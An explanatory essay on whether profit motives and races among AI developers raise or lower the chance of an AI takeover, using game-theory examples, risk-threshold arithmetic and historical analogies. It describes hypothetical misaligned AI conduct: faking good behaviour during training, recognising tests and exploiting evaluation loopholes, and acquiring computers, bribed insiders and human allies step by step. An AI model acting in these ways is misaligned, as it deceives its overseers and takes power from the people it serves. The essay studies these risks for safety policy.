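# Do greed and competition among firms and states make an AI takeover more or less likely?

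## What an AI takeover is, and how greed could affect it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over what happens to humanity, against human wishes or without human consent. No such event has happened, and experts disagree about whether one could. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some think that even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

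The companies and governments that build these systems want money and advantage over one another. Some people find this reassuring, because selfish owners keep power for themselves, want machines that obey them, and would try to stop a rival's machine from taking over. Others think the same motives are dangerous, because a developer who fears losing to a rival may release a system before anyone has made it safe. People who argue about this often mean different things by "takeover" and "greed".

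### What counts as a takeover

Most discussion concerns a coherent takeover, in which one AI system, or several acting together, gains control by following a plan. The usual explanation for such a plan is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. During training, getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score.

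*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how an AI takeover could happen. AI systems that can outsmart people, and whose goals conflict with human interests, may prefer a world they fully control, and may fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, an essay by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against building AI superior to all humans, counts a takeover as successful when the system controls "virtually every aspect of our world". By that definition, a takeover could take months, and people might survive it.

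In a gradual loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, often for good reasons, until they can no longer take them back. This involves no plan by the AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could bring this about, because those who resist the pressure to replace people would lose out to those who give in. The result still counts as control without consent because nobody agreed to it, even if everyone agreed to their own small step. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems get round human oversight or oppose it.

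A seizure of power by people who use AI differs from an AI takeover because the AI systems do what those people want. A general, for example, could take over a country with software and drones that replace the soldiers who might have refused his orders. Greed for power plainly makes such a coup more likely, which is a good reason to count coups separately from AI takeovers. But a coup can lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control them, which would give misaligned systems a chance to take power themselves.

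These boundaries are a choice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares published definitions of loss of control and finds no common one; some refer to control and others to oversight, and they differ on how capable the AI must be. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance when automatic selection of online content distorts how they see the world. By the definition above, that is a harm but not a takeover. The word "lasting" also matters, because evidence of severe damage does not establish permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of people's meaningful influence over civilization's course and of every realistic means of regaining it.

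### Greed, profit, competition and races

Self-interest, or greed, means that an actor counts only its own gains and losses. A minister who blocks a safety law because he would lose his seat over it acts from self-interest, even though no money changes hands. In a firm, self-interest is the profit motive. A company that sells the only AI tutor in a country and doubles the price is seeking profit without competing with anyone. Competition is a situation, rather than a motive, in which one actor's gain depends on doing better than others, as when two cancer charities apply for the same grant. A race is a competition in which finishing first brings a large extra reward, as when two drug companies pursue the same patent.

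A greedy monopolist therefore does not race. If it spends another year on testing, it loses a year of sales, but no rival takes the market in the meantime. Two laboratories that sincerely want the best for humanity may still race if each believes that the other would be less careful with the result. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an economic model of firms that develop a dangerous technology, opens with a real exchange about pausing. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men run businesses with a great deal of money at stake and gave up nothing by answering this way, so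 the exchange is weak evidence of good will. But a developer can consistently want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so first.

### The two arguments

The argument that selfishness prevents a takeover runs roughly as follows.

1. Customers pay for AI systems that follow instructions, so developers who want profit try to build systems that obey.
2. People who hold wealth or office want to keep it, so they do not hand lasting control to AI systems.
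3. Every firm and state would lose if a rival's AI system took over, so each has reason to watch the others' systems and to use its own against them.
4. A takeover needs a system that disobeys, that gains power its owners did not mean to give up, and that no rival stops.
5. Therefore self-interest makes a takeover unlikely.

Premises 1 and 2 depend only on greed, while premise 3 also depends on competition and on AI systems being roughly comparable in strength. The weak point in all three is the assumption that people will get what they want. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates the problem with an AI system whose sole aim is to maximize a company's revenue. Such a system might earn the company money for a time, giving a greedy owner no reason to object, until it had gathered enough influence to pursue revenue in harmful ways.

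The argument that racing brings a takeover about starts elsewhere.

1. Whoever first builds very capable AI expects a large reward, or at least expects to escape the loss that would follow if a rival got there first.
2. Making a system safe takes time and computing power that the developer could have spent on speed.
3. A takeover would harm everybody, but each developer counts only its own share of the harm.
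4. So each developer takes more risk than all of them would choose together, and has no reason to stop while the others carry on.
5. Hurried developers are more likely to release a misaligned system that is capable of taking control, and one such system may be enough.
6. Therefore racing makes a takeover more likely.

Premise 3 is about what economists call an external cost, which is harm from an actor's choice that falls on others and that the actor does not count. Bengio and colleagues note that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to pay for prevention. A takeover is unusual because the developer is also among the victims. Its owners have a strong reason for care because they could lose everything, but what they have is a tiny part of what everybody has.

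Premise 4 describes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two laboratories get 3 each if both are careful and 2 each if both hurry, while a laboratory that hurries alone gets 4 and leaves the careful one with 1. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If hurrying became so dangerous that a laboratory hurrying alone got 2 instead of 4, both hurrying would still be a Nash equilibrium, but so would both being careful. The laboratories would then need to trust each other enough to reach the better equilibrium.

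Much of the disagreement about AI races is over which of these games developers are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the common defence that "if we do not build it, they will". *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which, once the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) even though achieving it has negative expected value.

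The two arguments are mostly compatible. Greed might make every developer want an obedient system, but a race could still leave them too little time to build one. Working out which effect is larger requires breaking the probability of a takeover into parts.

### Splitting the chance into three factors

For a coherent takeover, the chance is the product of three others:

- Deployment: somebody deploys a misaligned system that is capable enough to attempt a takeover.
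- Opportunity: if so, the system could gain control, given the other people and AI systems around it.
- Failed response: if so, nobody stops it in time.

Each chance is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying them does not assume independence. Bengio and colleagues use a similar list for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity.

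Competition affects all three factors. It raises deployment because developers rush. It may lower opportunity if rivals have strong AI systems, because a misaligned system would have to overcome those too. It could raise or lower failed response, because firms have strong reasons to expose a rival's dangerous product but also to keep their own running. The numbers in the table are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

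| Imagined world | Deployment | Opportunity | Failed response | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Competition, strong mutual checks | 40% | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| Competition, weak mutual checks | 40% | 35% | 50% | 7% |
| Several firms under one common limit | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |

Competition doubles the chance of deployment here, so it is safer than monopoly only if it cuts opportunity by more than half. But if haste also raised the chance of a failed response from 50% to 70%, the 4% would become 5.6%, and monopoly would be safer.

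The chance that someone deploys such a system can rise with the number of developers, even if none of them hurries. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one of them does is 27%. PauseAI relies heavily on this point, arguing that most superintelligent systems might never attempt a takeover, but one attempt would be enough. The 27% figure is too high if the developers use the same methods and so make the same mistakes, but then the rivals' systems would share the flaw and offer poor protection against a takeover.

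The product leaves out gradual loss of control, which does not require any one fatal deployment. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore add a separate term for permanent outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe, and they require anyone who drops that term to state the assumption that its probability is zero. Competition could well make a coherent takeover less likely while making those outcomes more likely.

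### More or less likely than what?

In the table, competition with strong mutual checks is a little safer than a monopoly and four times as dangerous as several firms under one limit. So the question whether competition makes a takeover more likely has no answer until somebody names the alternative. The main candidates are these:

- A monopoly. One firm holds the technology. Greed and the external cost remain, the race is gone, and so are the rivals who might have checked the firm's systems.
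- Coordinated firms. Several firms remain, under a common rule, which is a limit that binds every developer at once, unlike a pledge by one.
- A single state project. Rivalry inside the country ends, but rivalry with other states may not, and whoever runs the project acquires the means for a human seizure of power.
- Developers who care about everyone's welfare. They would count the external cost in full, though they might still race if they distrusted one another.

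Fudenberg and Koh use a monopolist as one of their benchmarks, and prove that two competing firms in their model always push the technology at least as far as the monopolist would. But the model assumes that the danger depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, so a rival's systems cannot reduce it. The proof therefore does not test the claim that rivals keep one another's AI in check.

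Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares laboratories that race with laboratories that follow a common rule. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under the common rule, they take 69 months. The rule maximizes the laboratories' joint gain but ignores consumers' gains and everyone else's losses, so it does not measure what would be best for society. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which examines when profit-maximizing firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention, notes that they would find it easier to hold back if they counted any of the harm to society.

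Defenders of selfishness rarely say what they are comparing it with. In Premise 2 of their argument, they seem to contrast greedy owners with people who would give control away out of indifference or idealism. Premise 3 makes sense only if the alternative is a monopoly.

### What the models count as a disaster

Most formal models of AI races include a disaster that wipes out payoffs, rather than a takeover specifically. They often express its likelihood as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 1% a month gives a chance of about 11% over a year. The total is less than 12% because each month's risk applies only if the disaster has not already happened.

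The models define the disaster differently. For Gan, it is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI that destroys every laboratory's stake. For Fudenberg and Koh, it is a collapse after which no firm earns anything. Their starkest example is loss of control, but their mathematics would be the same if an accident led governments to close the industry permanently.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a much milder event than a takeover, closer to a ruinous product recall. In its race game, a company moves forward 1 unit per round if it plays safe and 1.5 if it does not. When the race ends, the winner may lose its entire payoff, and the risk grows with the number of unsafe rounds it has played. The loser runs no such risk, and nobody outside the game suffers.

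A company has less reason to be careful when the whole world shares the loss from its haste than when it bears that loss alone. Findings about one kind of disaster therefore need further argument before they can be applied to the other. These models fit gradual loss of control worst of all, because the firms' profits could keep rising while it happened.

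## Whether the profit motive leads developers to build safe systems

The argument from selfishness starts with the claim that developers who want profit will try to build AI systems that obey.

1. An AI system that disobeys its users is a bad product.
2. Customers stop buying bad products, insurers charge more to cover them, and courts make the seller pay for the damage.
3. A firm that loses control of its AI completely loses everything it has.
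4. So a firm that cares only about profit will spend enough on safety to prevent a takeover.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that stories of AI takeover need engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" and just call it building bridges. Fortune (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he compares the fear of a sudden takeover to imagining that engineers in 1960 would have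 put a thousand people on an untested jet and sent it across the Atlantic.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, bases his case more on ownership than on testing. He describes AI as code that people own and control, and thinks it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation with a partner at his firm, he argues that the free market should decide AI's future. But a system does not have to be alive to pursue the wrong aim. The agent that learned to go to the coin's old spot did so even though people owned and controlled its code.

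In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that market forces will do the most to keep people in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organizations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a machine that took orders too literally would never be given important decisions to make.

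### Whether customers notice in time

The profit motive gives developers good reason to fix faults that show early. If a travel company's chatbot promises refunds the company doesn't offer, the company notices within days and complains to its supplier. But a system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction gives nobody a reason to complain before then, and its good record leads people to give it more responsibility.

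Ordinary customer choice would not remove AI systems that behave perfectly until they are powerful enough to do as they like, though people disagree about whether such systems would arise at all. In an invented example, 60 of 100 systems are obedient, 30 make visible mistakes, and 10 are of this dangerous kind. Customers reject the 30 that make mistakes. The dangerous 10 then make up 14% of the 70 still on sale, up from 10% of the original 100, and customers have more confidence in all 70.

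Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that developers have advantages over a deceptive system because they can examine its internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and protect banks or power grids against attacks from any source. The value of these advantages depends on how well developers' tests work. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies heavily on such tests, and these findings make good behaviour in them weaker evidence of good behaviour after release, though they do not show that any model is hiding a plan.

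Even a developer that could find hidden faults might not profit from looking for them. If a thorough search costs $1 billion and customers cannot tell whether a developer has done it, one that skips the search can charge the same price and save the $1 billion. Independent auditors could solve this by certifying the search, but they would need access to the system and tests that it could not recognize as tests.

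### What happened in other industries

Jets became safe, as LeCun says, but it took decades, and TIME's editors added a note to his interview pointing out that the trial and error killed thousands of passengers. Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers, who used accident statistics to write regulations and improve designs as societies came to value human life more. This is a good reason to expect safer technology in general, but it is not evidence that the profit motive makes technology safer.

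The method also needs accidents that people survive and learn from. A takeover is lasting by definition, so nobody could use it to improve the next design. Smaller failures might give enough warning if AI systems try to resist control clumsily before any of them can do it well, but a system able to wait for a better opportunity would give less warning. Jets are also a favourable comparison because engineers eventually made them safe, unlike hydrogen airships.

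Narayanan and Kapoor, however, describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common, and list American steamboats, garment factories, meatpacking, mining and early aviation as examples. Companies cut corners because others bore the cost and because customers could not easily judge whether a product was safe. The races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs of their own practices. Some rules set standards enforced by inspectors, some made firms liable for harm, and others required labels or certificates so that buyers could tell which products were safe.

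Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that the market rewards safety comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture and introduced its cars cautiously, came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla, which critics accused of using customers as testers, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote. They think safety caused much of the difference in the companies' success. However, four companies are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind in large part because a regulator could take away its licence. Safety was profitable here partly because the state required it of companies that wanted to operate.

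Narayanan and Kapoor say that social media companies, by contrast, arguably paid too little attention to safety, and that TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more on algorithmic recommendations. When a car hits someone, people can usually trace the harm to the car, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute which social ills recommendation algorithms cause. A gradual loss of control would probably resemble social media, since no single product would be clearly to blame. In a coherent takeover, the cause might be obvious, but only once it was too late for customers to switch to a competitor.

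Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act on safety rather than leave it to the market. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they urge governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks, and warn that governments may otherwise have to take more drastic action. They also admit that many readers who find their account of AI's economic effects useful do not accept their views on safety.

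Andreessen objects that the profit motive also drives support for regulation. He compares campaigners for AI rules to the Baptists who supported alcohol prohibition in the 1920s, and some AI executives to the bootleggers who made fortunes from it. He says large companies back rules that keep out new competitors, just as big banks turned the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis to their advantage. This is a reason to look closely at who benefits from a rule, but it does not show that the market would provide safety without one. A rule that protects large companies may still reduce danger.

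For now, AI companies mostly set their own rules. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. A purely selfish firm might adopt such a framework to reassure customers or head off regulation, and would follow it only as long as doing so was profitable.

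### How much risk a greedy firm would accept

Pinker, like LeCun, says that people can decide not to build a dangerous AI. In 2018 he also thought companies had little financial reason to build one. He wrote in Popular Science that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, partly because it would be "commercially dubious". Investors have since put enormous sums into companies that are trying to build it. LeCun has claimed that, at worst, nobody will find a way to make advanced AI safe and so nobody will deploy it. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* replies that the real disagreement is over how much warning people would get and how reliably companies like Meta would stop.

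According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies found in 2025 that their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. That may have been sensible, but it means they reduced an uncertain danger and accepted what remained of it rather than holding the models back.

A simple calculation shows how much danger a selfish firm would accept. Suppose a firm is worth V today and would be worth V + G after a successful launch. There is a chance p that the launch ends in disaster and the firm loses everything. The launch then has an expected value of (1 − p)(V + G), while staying put is worth V. The firm does better by launching whenever

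p < G / (G + V).

If a firm has $1 trillion to lose (V) and $500 billion to gain (G), it should launch at any risk below one in three. The threshold is higher for firms with less to lose. A start-up worth $10 billion with the same potential gain would accept a risk of up to 98%. A rival that is about to take the firm's market also raises the threshold, because it lowers V, which is what the firm keeps if it does not launch.

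Someone who also counted the harm to everybody else, H, would launch only if p were below G / (G + V + H). The launch may also benefit other people in ways the firm cannot charge for, and these benefits count toward G because people get them only if things go well. The table uses the trillion-dollar firm and invented values for the rest.

| What the decision-maker counts | Highest acceptable risk |
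|---|---|
| The firm's own gains and losses | 1 in 3 |
| Also $100 trillion of harm to others | about 1 in 200 |
| Also 8 billion lives at $1 million each, instead of the $100 trillion | about 1 in 16,000 |
| The same lives, and $5 trillion of benefits to others | about 1 in 1,500 |

The firm in this example would pay up to $15 billion to lower the risk by one percentage point, because it has $1.5 trillion at stake. But it would stop paying long before the risk became acceptable to people outside the firm.

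Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any number on p. They argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They may be right, but that does not make a selfish firm safer. When nobody can measure the risk, a firm can easily persuade itself that it is below one in three, even though nobody can show that it is below 1 in 16,000.

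People make a firm's decisions, and a takeover might kill them too. Suppose an executive owns 1% of the firm, a stake worth $10 billion, and a successful launch would add $5 billion to it. If she cared only about this money, her threshold would also be one in three. If she also valued her own survival at $100 billion, it would fall to 5/115, or about 4%. This large drop is the best reason to think that selfishness offers some protection, but 4% is still about 700 times the risk in the third row of the table. Her threshold would fall to that level only if she valued her survival at $80 trillion.

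An executive's interest in her own survival could also give her a reason to hurry, if she expects AI to cure a disease that would otherwise kill her. And if she believes that a rival will launch an equally dangerous system next month, holding back does little to save her.

Shareholders with savings spread across the economy have more to lose than V, since a takeover could wipe out all their investments. If the firm's owners together had other assets worth $100 trillion, their selfish threshold would be about 1 in 200. To act on that threshold, they would have to know the risk and be able to overrule the managers.

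### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm count harm that it would otherwise ignore. If an AI system causes an accident that costs other people $20 billion, a trillion-dollar firm can pay in full. A firm that expects courts to make it pay will treat the $20 billion as its own loss and take precautions accordingly. Some of those precautions would also make a takeover less likely, if the same faults cause accidents and takeovers.

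Liability gives a firm no further incentive to prevent harm beyond the value of what it owns, because courts cannot collect more than that and shareholders generally lose only what they invested. In the calculation above, the disaster has already cost the firm all of V, so a lawsuit for H would not increase its loss. After a takeover, there might also be no court to hear the case.

Insurers face the same limit, because they can promise only what they can pay. An insurer that covers the first $10 billion of damage has good reason to inspect the firm's safety work, but it stands to lose no more than $10 billion even if the damage is greater. An insurer that expects no claims after a takeover has no reason to charge for the risk of a takeover.

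A government could try to charge firms in advance instead. Valuing 8 billion lives at $1 million each gives a total of $8,000 trillion, so even a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing them all has an expected cost of $8 trillion, eight times what the firm is worth. The firm could not afford a fee or premium that reflected the danger, so a government that took these figures seriously would have to forbid the launch until the risk was lower.

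Narayanan and Kapoor recognize part of this problem. They note that liability works poorly when people cannot establish what caused a harm, and that a very powerful company with a poor attitude to accidents "might take down civilization with it", so its eventual failure would be little comfort. They give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They argue that no company should become so powerful, and they favour more competition and openly available models. But they concede that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed.

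### When AI companies sell to other companies

Much of the profit in AI comes from selling a model to businesses that build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one provider and several competing firms. In its example, travel agencies use the provider's model for a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, it hurts the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

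The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the price of access, decides how much further safety training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell. Safety training makes accidents less frequent, but each additional training example helps less than the one before. The provider's training data benefit every firm, but suit each firm's needs less well than its own data.

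Each firm wants to reach a certain level of safety, which Tsoy writes as

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here b is the cost of accidents that training could prevent, A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of an additional training example, and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 1 and bA/λ is 100, the firm aims for a level of 10. It adds 6 if the provider's work gives it 4, and nothing if the provider's work gives it 12. So firms do less when the provider does more, but the total never falls. If accidents became four times as costly, each firm would aim for 20.

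Competition raises this target above the level that would maximize the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Its gain from those customers is partly the other agencies' loss, so the industry as a whole gains less. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, his formulas give a level of safety about 53% higher than the firms would choose if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit.

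Tsoy's result supports competition over a cartel of the same firms, but it does not show that a market with many firms is safer than one with few. Each firm's safety target falls as the number of firms grows, because each then has a smaller business to protect. Making the products more alike first lowers the target and later raises it.

The provider has weaker incentives. It earns money from safety only through higher access fees, and in bargaining it gets only part of what its work is worth to the firms. The firms might all gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately and does not pay for the benefit to the others. The provider may therefore invest less in safety than would maximize even the industry's profits. It does better with a fixed subscription than with charges based on use, because a subscription does not discourage firms from using the model and leaves more profit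 to share.

Tsoy considers several remedies:

- A minimum level of safety for the firms' products raises safety when it exceeds what they would have chosen, and does not reduce the provider's investment.
- A minimum for the provider's own model also raises safety or leaves it unchanged, even though the firms may cut back their own spending.
- Higher fines for accidents raise b and so increase investment, at the cost of lower profits.
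- Subsidies for safety training increase investment without reducing profits, but they cost public money. A subsidy to the provider can make up for what the firms fail to pay it.

If the minimum is too strict, the firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. He discusses an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with only one firm and a different cost of safety, in which a weak safety rule can reduce investment.

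Tsoy motivates his model with toxicity, malicious use and misinformation, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The accidents in his model happen often enough to affect a firm's costs, and they become steadily rarer with more training. A firm can pay for one and stay in business. None of this holds for a takeover, which would happen once and could destroy the firm along with its customers. He also assumes that access to AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business, so no firm in the model can gain enough to justify a reckless launch. The fact that competition makes his travel agencies more cautious is therefore weak evidence about competition between the companies that build the most capable models.

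Tsoy's account of the provider applies better to takeover risk. A hidden, dangerous aim would most likely come from the original model, and a travel agency could not be expected to find it by training a chatbot on booking questions. The provider's safety work therefore matters most for preventing a takeover, but customers may fail to pay for it. A minimum safety requirement for the provider would help if inspectors could measure safety correctly. Tsoy measures it by the amount of training, but an inspector who confirmed that a developer had done all the required training would still not know whether the model behaved well only when it recognized a test.

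## Whether selfish people would refuse to hand over power

A misaligned system that gets past its developer's tests would still need money, computers, factories and probably weapons to take over, and people already own or command all of these. One argument is that even a very clever AI system could not acquire them, because owners would guard their wealth and officials their positions, and their interests conflict, so no single bargain could win them all over.

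AI Impacts provides some of the best support for this view, arguing that people are powerful mainly because they can draw on what their society has built up, and only slightly because of their own intelligence. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but nowhere near enough to dominate the world. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

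An AI system would likewise depend on the rights, jobs and contacts that people allowed it. Its owners would probably keep what it earned, and employers would hesitate to use a system whose aims they could not check. AI Impacts applies this argument to systems somewhat more capable than people, and accepts that more powerful ones might take control in the long run.

### Using what other people own

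An AI system can control a company's money without owning any of it if the system chooses suppliers, negotiates prices and pays the invoices. AI Impacts gives the example of a system that writes effective advertisements that also slightly further its own goals. The owner still gets the sales, and so has no reason to complain.

A system could also trade, for example by writing software for customers under a false name and renting computers with the proceeds. The firm renting out the computers would not think it was giving up power, because selling computing time is its business. Checking the customer's identity would cost money and might lose the firm the sale.

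Owners also depend on employees, who have much less to lose. Suppose a technician earns $80,000 a year at a data centre worth $10 billion. A bribe of $1 million is more than twelve years' pay for her, but only 0.01% of the data centre's value. The owner would never accept that amount, but the technician has the password and might.

People sell control openly, too. Founders sell their companies, and a minister may lease a port to a foreign firm because the money arrives before the next election and any trouble will come after he retires. Selfish people guard power when losing it would hurt them, but they have a reason to sell it when they can keep the return and leave most of the risk to others.

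### A manager who suspects his AI system

Suppose a manager will earn $10 million this year from an AI system that he suspects is misaligned. A hundred companies use copies of it. He thinks the copies together create a 1% chance of a takeover, with each adding an equal share. He values what he would lose in a takeover, including his life, at $2 billion. These figures are invented.

| His situation | Risk removed if he refuses | What that is worth to him | Cost of refusing |
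|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor would hire his copy tomorrow | None | Nothing | $10 million |
| Nobody would replace him, but the other 99 companies carry on | 0.01 percentage points | $200,000 | $10 million |
| He alone decides whether any company uses the system | 1 percentage point | $20 million | $10 million |

If he acts out of greed, he will keep the system in the first two situations and shut it down in the third. His character and suspicions are the same in all three, so his choice changes only because a different share of the danger depends on him.

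Even when he alone decides, he would keep the system at any risk below 0.5%, because he counts only his own losses.

If all hundred managers are in his position, each gains $10 million and bears an expected loss of $20 million. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so they have a selfish reason to support a ban on the system but not to give it up first.

The manager could also report his suspicions to a regulator. If he could do this anonymously, he would lose the $10 million only if the regulator banned the system everywhere, which would be worth $20 million to him. If reporting would cost him the money even without a ban, he would report only if he thought a ban was more likely than not. Protecting people who report dangerous systems could therefore make greed a reason to report them, if they have convincing evidence.

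### Whether conflicting interests help

The owners' conflicting interests might not protect them, because an AI system could offer each person a different deal and might not need everyone to accept. Those conflicts would protect them if it had to make one deal with everybody.

Suppose an AI needs four resources to take over, and each person who holds one has a 5% chance of giving it up, independently of the others. If each resource has one holder, the AI's chance of getting all four is 1 in 160,000. If each has twenty rival holders, any of whom can supply enough of it, the chance rises to about 17%. Competition makes a takeover much easier in this example.

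The result depends on how much the system needs. If it had to win over most of the twenty holders of each resource, having many owners would protect very well against a takeover. The holders might also refuse for a shared reason, such as being able to reliably identify AI customers, and then the 17% figure would be far too high. But a system that obtained money first could use it to buy computers, so each success might make the next more likely.

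In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small forces have conquered large regions in this step-by-step way. He cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, and the Spaniards Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who set out to conquer the Aztecs in 1519 and the Incas in 1530. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror wins one contest, gains allies, and uses them in the next. While Cortés was still fighting the Aztecs, native allies made up 98% of his army.

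Kokotajlo is answering people who think an AI system would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He stresses that the conquerors' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He expects an AI takeover to be mostly non-military, but thinks the AI could gather support in a similar way.

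Cortés's allies cared about power and saw the Spaniards as useful against their rivals. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant cites Matthew Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to argue that local peoples routinely sought allies against one another, especially against the strongest power nearby. On this account, the local peoples and the Spaniards were using each other. The Tlaxcalans, who fought beside Cortés, were treated better than other peoples after the conquest, so their choice was not obviously foolish.

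The same participant points out that the Spaniards at first left most local rulers and tribute systems in place, and that direct control took far longer to establish. The last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933. The conquest is therefore a poor precedent for rapid, complete control, but a better one for a situation in which rivals let in an outsider for their own reasons and later cannot remove it.

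Disease also complicates the analogy. Smallpox and other illnesses killed huge numbers of people in the Americas and threw their societies into disorder, so Cortés and Pizarro did not face these empires at full strength, though Afonso had no such help in the Indian Ocean. The conquerors may also have been less clever than they seem. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population to excuse their own brutality, which is a reason to distrust their accounts of easily outwitted opponents. Kokotajlo himself says that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

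Nobody has ever conquered the whole world, although each conquest is supposed to make the next one easier. Kokotajlo replies that empires become harder to hold together as distances grow, languages multiply and outside threats fade. An AI system that could copy itself and communicate instantly might escape some of those limits, if its copies kept the same aims. But unlike Cortés, it would start out running on machines that somebody else could switch off.

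### Whether AI systems can win human help

A person who knowingly helps an AI system take power might betray it for a better offer. If a plot needed twenty such people and each had an independent 10% chance of informing on it, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be only about 12%. Greed therefore offers some protection, but not when the people helping the AI think they are helping a colleague or an ordinary customer, because they don't know there is a plot to report.

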